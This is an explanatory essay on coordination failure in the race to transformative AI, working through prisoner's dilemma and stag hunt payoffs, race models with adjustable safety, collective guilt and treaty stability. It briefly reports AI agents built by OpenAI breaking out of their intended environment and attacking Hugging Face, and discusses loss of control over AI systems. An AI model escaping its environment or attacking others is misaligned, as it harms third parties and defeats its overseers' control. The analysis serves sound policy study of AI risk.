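# Coordination failure in the race to transformative AI, and the collective guilt of those who bring a catastrophe about

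## What is a race to transformative AI, and what does collective guilt mean?

A race to transformative AI is a contest in which companies, states and research teams try to be the first to build AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and in which they can move faster by accepting lower safety. Many participants fear how it could end. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of AI research. They wrote that every company and every country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." So people with influence over the speed say that none of them can reduce it alone. If the race ended in catastrophe, many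 people would have contributed to a result that hardly any of them wanted. It is unclear who should then be blamed, and whether blame or guilt would help the participants cooperate better.

### Who is racing, and for what

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers use terms based on what AI can do. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define AGI more strictly, as systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. "Superintelligence" usually means AI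 far beyond human ability. These terms overlap, but a system could transform an economy without meeting either definition of AGI.

The companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a mathematical model of two AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that stands still while the other advances earns less, even if the race has no finish line. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, more than any company before it. Companies also compete to hire the researchers who do the technical work, which gives those researchers some leverage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible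 practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Governments have a different goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, trace the argument for it to the hope of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Both are quoted in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express.

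Such remarks conflate two quantities, first-mover advantage and enmity. First-mover advantage is how much more the first to build the technology gains than the second. Enmity is how much worse a participant finds a rival's safe success than its own. A company may stand to gain a great deal by finishing first but have low enmity, because it thinks a careful rival's success would be nearly as good for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the prize for finishing first is as large as governments suppose. A small lead may not give dominance, and a state with good spies can steal the leading model. But participants can still start a race for a prize that doesn't exist if they believe it does.

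Safety work slows AI development because it takes time and people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks companies to take long enough to align their models (make them behave as developers intend), build safeguards, and let outside evaluators confirm the result. UA.News reports that his company, Anthropic, has since postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. Smaller experiments continued and will recover part of the delay, but a rival that did none of this would still have gained several weeks.

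Fudenberg and Koh model the problem by tracking AI capabilities and knowledge of how to keep AI safe. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest speed at which firms can develop capabilities, and the risk of disaster appears once capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose safety advances at half the top speed of development. If firms race at top speed for two years from a level start, the leading models will be one year's worth of development beyond what anyone knows how to make safe, and closing the gap would take a complete pause of two years. The risk continues during the pause because the existing models remain.

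Extra time does not always help much, though. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Advocates of racing make a related argument that alignment researchers need to study the newest systems, so slowing AI development would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument but dispute the advocates' conclusion in favor of racing.

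A government can order companies racing on its territory to slow down, but racing states have no such authority above them and would have to agree among themselves. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes this as requiring unprecedented international coordination. In practice, the race between companies and the race between states intensify each other. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading American companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that they compete with one another under a White House that does not want to lose the country's edge over China. Companies also use the race between states as an argument against regulation, as OpenAI did when it opposed certain regulations on the ground that they would hurt American prospects against China.

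States may not be racing at all. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought they were not, because governments invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models. They also warned that a state that acts as if a race were under way may cause its opponent to start one. The remarks by Trump and Bessent are evidence that some people in Washington believe there is a race, but a national programme would be stronger evidence of the race itself.

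### Two ways to end up racing

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium is stable but can still be bad for every participant.

The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences that gave it its name. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to express the case for racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

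| Prisoner's dilemma | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore best for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

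The stag hunt is a different trap. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. Some writers call it a trust dilemma. With restraint in the place of the stag, the payoffs in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* give this table:

| Stag hunt | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
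| **A races** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one the participants reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 2*p* to A on average and racing is worth 1, so A should show restraint only if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever the value of *p*.

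When both sides race, either game ends in a coordination failure, an outcome that every participant likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. In a stag hunt, a participant races only to pre-empt a rival that might otherwise act first. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it fully trusted its rival not to.

Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. The literature review in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of two states deciding whether to build superintelligence, lists Katzke and Futerman, and Young, among those who see a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by altering the first table. They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the prize may be smaller than it looks. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, but this is true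 only of strict dominance. With the new numbers, A gets 3 either way if B shows restraint and still does better by racing if B races, so racing never leaves A worse off. The altered table is on the border between the two games, and it becomes a stag hunt if the payoff of racing alone falls slightly below 3.

### Responsibility, blame and guilt

Suppose four people share a flat. They have all noticed that the washing machine's hose leaks, but each has left it to the others to call a repairer. Then Tom runs a wash, the hose bursts, and the water ruins the downstairs neighbour's ceiling.

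Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Tom and the other three all have it, since a phone call from any of them would have prevented the flood. Tom is also the precipitating actor, because his choice directly triggered the damage. In a race, that term also covers a participant who starts the race or speeds it up. Moral responsibility means being open to justified blame or praise. A visitor who switched on the machine without knowing about the leak would have caused the flood without being morally responsible for it. Smiley notes in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that philosophers who write about collective responsibility rarely examine the notion of moral responsibility they rely on, but make clear that it involves more than causation.

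Liability is a duty to pay for or repair harm, and it can exist without fault. The lease might oblige the tenants to pay for the ceiling even if a hose in good condition had burst without warning. Blame comes from other people, and it can be unfair, as when the neighbour reproaches only Tom because Tom answered the door. Guilt is Tom's distress about what he did or, mostly in this case, failed to do. Shame is distress about what he is or how he appears, such as being careless or being thought careless by the neighbours. None of these guarantees the others. Tom may pay and feel nothing, or feel guilty about a flood he could not have foreseen.

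"Collective guilt" has two meanings. Psychologists use it for the guilt a person feels over what his or her group did. A new flatmate who moves in a week after the flood may feel it on meeting the neighbour, because "we" flooded him, though she did nothing. Philosophers use it for the disputed claim that the household itself is guilty, in addition to any guilt of Tom and the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) similarly distinguishes collective responsibility, which attaches to groups, from the responsibility of separate individuals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, most thinking about responsibility started from relations among friends, neighbours, co-workers and family, and work on groups has extended it to cases such as toxic spills, corporate fraud and unsafe products. Theories differ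 on whether a company could feel guilt as well as be guilty.

The same distinction would apply in AI. An engineer who feels guilty about a system that colleagues released has collective guilt in the psychologists' sense. Someone who says that the AI industry is guilty is using the philosophers' sense, and the claim could be true even if nobody in the industry felt guilty. People can also ask for shared responsibility without mentioning guilt. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had built broke out of their intended environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had been its own.

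### Guilt after an event and guilt before it

Guilt can improve cooperation after a catastrophe only if there are survivors who can cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad morally. Most of humanity could survive such an event, with governments still able to negotiate. Extinction would leave no one, and a permanent loss of control to AI systems might leave people who could feel guilt but do little about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so nothing the firms do afterwards affects the game.

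Guilt felt after the event can therefore affect later cooperation only if the harm was limited or the disaster was a near miss. The Hugging Face incident was one such case. Amodei points out that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and says it forced the company to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). His remark could reflect guilt, but it could equally reflect fear or embarrassment.

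Anticipated guilt, the guilt people expect to feel if they go ahead, can influence them even if nobody would survive the catastrophe, because it acts before they choose. The prisoner's dilemma above shows its effect if we treat the payoffs as real quantities. Suppose the people who decide for A expect guilt to reduce their payoff by *c* points if they race. If the rival holds back, racing brings 4 − *c* and restraint brings 3, so restraint is better once *c* is above 1. If the rival races, racing brings 2 − *c* and restraint brings 0, so restraint is better only once *c* is above 2. If *c* is between 1 and 2 for both sides, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. If *c* is above 2 for both, each will hold back whatever the other does.

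No known study has measured anticipated guilt among AI developers, so the size of *c* is unknown. It may be small for those who accept the replaceability argument, the claim that taking part makes no difference because someone else would have done the same. Expected guilt can also count against restraint in the table. Amodei writes that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, and a leader who believes this might expect to feel guilty about holding back.

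## Why would developers who all fear disaster cut back on safety?

In the tables above, each side either holds back or races, but a developer can also do slightly less safety work than it thinks wise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. No team in the model prefers disaster to any other outcome, yet the teams usually end up running a large risk of one.

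### A race with adjustable safety

Several teams (*n* of them) compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.3.

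The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. In the example just given, the less capable team wins and the chance of disaster is 90%. The losing teams never finish, so they do no harm.

The number μ is how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team can add one point to its score by dropping every precaution, while skill can add up to ten, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, skipping precautions is almost the only way to win.

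Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

### Why each team cuts a little more

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all teams are then in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

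If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team can expect a payoff of *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival wins, so winning is worth *se* more than losing. The higher chance of winning therefore raises its expected payoff by ε × *se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. This lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*.

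The team goes on cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost. It stops when *se*/μ equals 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, no team gains by reducing safety, so every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety and the risk of disaster are both one half. Suppose both teams start at complete safety. If one stays there, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67% but creates an 18% chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, and the replies keep falling until both teams end up at 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of those wins now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would prefer to return to complete safety, but a team that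 did so alone would lose more by falling behind than it gained in safety.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
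|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if *x* is larger than the denominator. As long as μ is no larger than the denominator, the risk of disaster is

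1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

For two teams with *e* = 1, this means each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability is two thirds on average, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67%. Weaker teams take fewer precautions because a team that knows it is weak will seldom win if it is careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the level that every team chose when teams had no information.

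With public information, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader's safety is *s*. To overtake it, the second team must drop its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its margin is larger than *e*. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is

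1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ)

where the last term applies only if μ is larger than *e*. Between two teams the margin is one third on average, which gives 67% when *e* = 1.

Private and public information give the same risk in the top two rows because their formulas are equal when *e* = 1 and μ is at most 1. The risks differ when capability matters more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. Public information is the most dangerous here because a strong leader will cut back on safety if even one rival is close. With private information, a reckless winner is possible only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as μ grows.

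Adding teams raises every figure in the table. When teams have no information about capabilities, each team in a race of five wins only one time in five, so the extra danger it creates seldom matters to it, while a given cut in safety improves its chances as much as before. When capabilities are public, the gap between the best two teams shrinks on average from one third to one sixth. When capabilities are private, adding teams has two opposing effects. Each team takes fewer precautions at a given capability, but the winner is more likely to be strong, and strong teams are more careful. If μ is large enough, the second effect is larger. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

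Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar effect of the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry is more fragmented, firms shift resources towards speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

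### How hostile do the teams have to be?

The effect of halving enmity depends on what the two teams know. With no information, the risk falls from 50% to zero, because winning is worth so little more than losing that even a small cut in safety isn't worthwhile. With public information, the leader doubles its safety at any given margin, and it takes complete precautions whenever it leads by more than one half, which happens in a quarter of races. With private information, safety rises by only a third. A strong team can't tell whether it has a close rival, so it still cuts safety in case it does, and even the strongest team's safety is no higher than 0.67. Public information is safer than private information when enmity is low because a leader that can see its rival is far behind can be careful without losing the race.

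The first two rows of the table make the extreme assumption that *e* = 1, meaning that a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A team that is about to lose then gives up nothing by gambling. Few AI developers can think this way if they take "disaster" to include human extinction. A company that would only lose customers to a careful rival has an *e* close to 0. Some governments may be nearer to 1. Bessent's remark about China taking the lead would put him there if he meant it literally, although politicians often exaggerate.

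Yet the risk is large even without such hostility. At *e* = 0.5, each team finds a rival's safe success much better than a disaster, but the risk is still between 42% and 72% if the teams know at least their own capability. In the private case, some risk remains even as enmity approaches zero, and for two teams with μ = 1 it approaches 33%. A team that slows down slightly in that case loses to rivals that are slightly less capable and take fewer precautions, so even a team that hardly minds losing has a reason not to slow down. Each team may therefore accept a somewhat higher chance of disaster for a better chance of winning, even though disaster is the outcome it likes least.

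Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the no-information case is also easy to solve when enmities differ. Two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 both choose complete safety. If the enmity of one team rises to 1, that team chooses a safety level of about 0.68. The other drops to about 0.78, even though its own preferences have not changed, and the risk of disaster becomes 28%. The moderate team cuts back because its rival is now likely to win with a dangerous system, which makes losing worse.

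In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find the same kind of contagion between states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They expect democracies to mind more than autocracies, and in their model a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Their view of autocracies comes from research on military casualties and may not carry over to AI. The contagion requires only that one side be more careless than the other, whatever its form of government.

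Developers who are trying to act responsibly may also disagree about how dangerous a system is, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. In the 2013 model, every team knows what risk it is taking. If teams had to guess, the winner would tend to be one that had underestimated the danger and so taken fewer precautions.

### When luck matters

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which winning is partly a matter of luck. They call the strength of the link between performance and victory "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of zero, each state is equally likely to win. At 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and at 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model becomes the 2013 model.

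Luck makes racing safer in most cases, because cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chances of winning. It also changes the finding about public knowledge. In a case with high enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information more dangerous than private only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that, close rivals who know each other's capability quickly become more careful, since sacrificing safety no longer settles who wins. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks. Secrecy between bitter rivals, which is advice one might take from the 2013 model, could therefore be harmful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

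Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When the Americans learned the real numbers in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the claim that a state which wrongly thinks it is behind will race harder. But it concerns the number of missiles, and is little evidence of whether either side neglected precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, one for each combination of information and distance between the rivals, so the cases don't test it.

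They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, each state takes fewer precautions, because the benefit of its own care depends partly on what the other does. In the no-information case with the highest enmity, safety falls by half when winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. This version is probably closer to the AI industry, where several companies run very capable models at the same time.

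### When teams can wait and watch

Real developers can see what their rivals release and change course, rather than choosing a safety level once and then finding out who won. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this. At intermediate levels of risk, their two firms are in a kind of stag hunt, in which restraint means keeping capabilities in line with what the firms know how to make safe. In one numerical example, a leading firm that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival never slows, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make racing its best reply. The 2013 model leaves out the possibility that rivals might respond to restraint with restraint, and to that extent it is too pessimistic about races in which firms can observe one another.

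People seem to respond to what a rival has just done. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but raised the participant's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum was higher, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

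The researchers explored the data from 338 participants further and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker, barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. The setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when everyone shares the disaster.

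In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that have a different reason to wait: they learn over time how to use a technology safely. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. Both states would always rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology with perfect safety, unless its rival ends the race first.

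In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and one state begins ahead of the other. If the powerful version has a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the other catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can, whether or not one is ahead. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop waiting, which would raise the total chance of disaster. Economists call this risk compensation. These figures come from the safest equilibrium the model allows, so states that failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

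Any further improvement in safety still lowers the total risk once the states are already deploying the most powerful version at every stage. They reach that point sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals deploy even dangerous versions. Risk compensation is therefore more of a problem between moderate rivals, who might have waited if the technology had been less safe. If AI companies have low enmity towards each other, the problem is greater for them than for hostile governments, though nobody has measured the enmity of either.

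Stafford and colleagues also dispute the earlier claim that a close race is the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the trailing state still has a fair chance of winning, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. While its rival is behind, the leader may also take more risks, to finish before the rival causes a disaster. If the trailing state has no realistic chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and a wide gap is then safer than a close race.

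The models differ on whether rivals should know each other's progress and on whether a close race is worse than an uneven one. The answers depend on how much luck is involved and on whether waiting makes the technology safer, both of which are hard to measure for AI. But in the 2013 model and both later models of states, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims.

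## If everyone prefers mutual restraint, what stops them from agreeing to it?

Rivals who would all gain from more caution have reason to sign an agreement, but any of them could break it later. It will last only if each side wants to keep its word when it expects the others to do the same. This is true in a stag hunt, provided the sides trust each other enough, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which one inequality determines which of these games two countries are playing.

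### One model, two games

The countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, so restraint in this model means pursuing AGI more slowly and safely, not giving it up. The winner receives a payoff of *A*, and the other country, which can still adopt the technology, receives *B*. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both face an expected harm *c* from misuse, uncontrolled AI or war.

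If a country accelerates while its rival does not, its chance of winning rises from one half to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but the country also bears the cost *c*, which neither country would otherwise face. If the rival is already racing, accelerating raises the country's chance of winning from *x* to one half. The gain is just as large, and accelerating adds no danger because the rival has already exposed both countries to *c*.

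If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, racing is therefore best whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from racing is 2, and a country's payoffs are as follows.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both show restraint** | 6 | 6 |
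| **It races alone** | 7 | 5 |
| **Both race** | 5 | 3 |
| **It shows restraint alone** | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, both countries race and get 5, although they could have had 6. When *c* is 3, a country loses by being the only one to race, but it still does better to race if it expects its rival to.

In the model, both countries see the same payoffs. Suppose instead that one government puts the cost at 1 and the other at 3. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one knows this, so it races too, and ends up with 3 by its own reckoning instead of 6. One government's concern about the danger therefore won't prevent a race unless its rival comes to share it.

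### How much trust does restraint need?

Abraham and colleagues do not say how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back, but one can calculate it from their payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Racing brings the gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in any case. It adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have held back, so the expected extra cost is *pc*. Restraint is worthwhile only if this cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

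*p* ≥ (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*

In the example with *c* = 3, the rival must be at least two-thirds likely to show restraint for restraint to be worthwhile. At 70%, restraint is worth 4.5 on average and racing 4.4. At 60%, restraint is worth 4.0 and racing 4.2. So two governments could both sincerely prefer a treaty to a race and still race if each thought the other only 60% likely to comply. With *c* = 1, the formula gives a required probability of 2, so no amount of trust would be enough.

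### Restraint over many rounds

Countries can change course as AI develops, so the race resembles a repeated game, and in many games repetition makes cooperation easier. A player that cheats in one round can expect its partner to retaliate in the next. This threat fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both cheat in it. Since both will cheat in the last round, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, cooperation can survive.

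AGI would end the game, but nobody knows in advance when, so Abraham and colleagues give it a fixed chance, *h*, of arriving in each round. (Their own symbol stands for the chance that it doesn't arrive.) Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI that depend on how fast each develops it. Under one agreement they consider, both countries hold back until one of them races, and the penalty is that both then race for good.

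The effect is easiest to see if the ordinary returns are the same at any pace. A country that breaks the agreement has an advantage for only one round, because its rival races from the next round on. It gains from cheating only if AGI arrives in that round, so the expected gain is *h* times (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). But somebody will always be racing from then on, so the country loses *c* whenever AGI comes. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, the expected gain is 2*h* and the loss is 1. At *h* = 0.1, the gain is only 0.2, so the agreement holds even though both countries would have raced if they had played only once. If *h* is above one half, the gain is larger than the loss and the country does better by cheating.

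Ordinary returns can strengthen the agreement. If steady development earns more than a mutual sprint, a party that cheats loses the difference in every remaining round before AGI. The expected number of such rounds is nine when *h* is 0.1 but only one when *h* is 0.5. A large, quick profit from racing while others hold back would weaken the agreement.

Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI is constant, but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. The threat of retaliation would then be weakest just before AGI. If both sides knew when cheating would become worthwhile, they would expect to race from then on, and the agreement could unravel backward from that point, as it does in a game with a known last round. The stag hunt avoids this problem because a side that cheats loses more than it gains, even if AGI is certain to arrive in the current round.

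The length of a round also matters. It is the time a country can race before its rival notices and responds. AGI is more likely to arrive within a year than within a month, so a country that needs a year to detect cheating can deter less of it than one that needs a month.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China. In the simplest model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Repeated play intensifies the competition, as does the possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential and other risks that accumulate over time.

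### Would a treaty be stable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a safety treaty between the United States and China would be very unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes his 2024 argument that governments that took the risk seriously would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. Each would be tempted to race to superintelligence, and would fear that the other was about to. He adds that countries have struggled even with climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem.

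The 2026 essay replies with a model in which restraint means not building superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to the rival's safe system is worth −1, and losing control of the system is worth −9 to everyone. If the risk of losing control is 5%, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 from mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20%, building alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a side that trusts its rival not to build will not build either, and the game is a stag hunt.

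The change comes at a risk of 10%. More generally, if losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at 1/(*k* + 1). The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had claimed that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only if losing control is no worse than winning is good. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise doubts that going fast is clearly in the self-interest of those who do it.

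The essay is right that fear of losing can never turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff of losing does not affect whether a side would build if its rival held back. But the more a side fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before holding back itself. At a risk of 20%, the payoffs above imply that a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, that threshold rises to 71%. Aschenbrenner could therefore concede that the race is a stag hunt and still expect the treaty to collapse.

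The essay also assumes that a side gives up nothing by waiting. One reader objected that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this would accept a higher risk before agreeing to wait.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. It argues that these premises make a race dangerous even for the winner. If a project threatened to make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, that country would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power could also destroy its builders if they lost control of it. And the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government.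 The paper concludes that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected a rival to.

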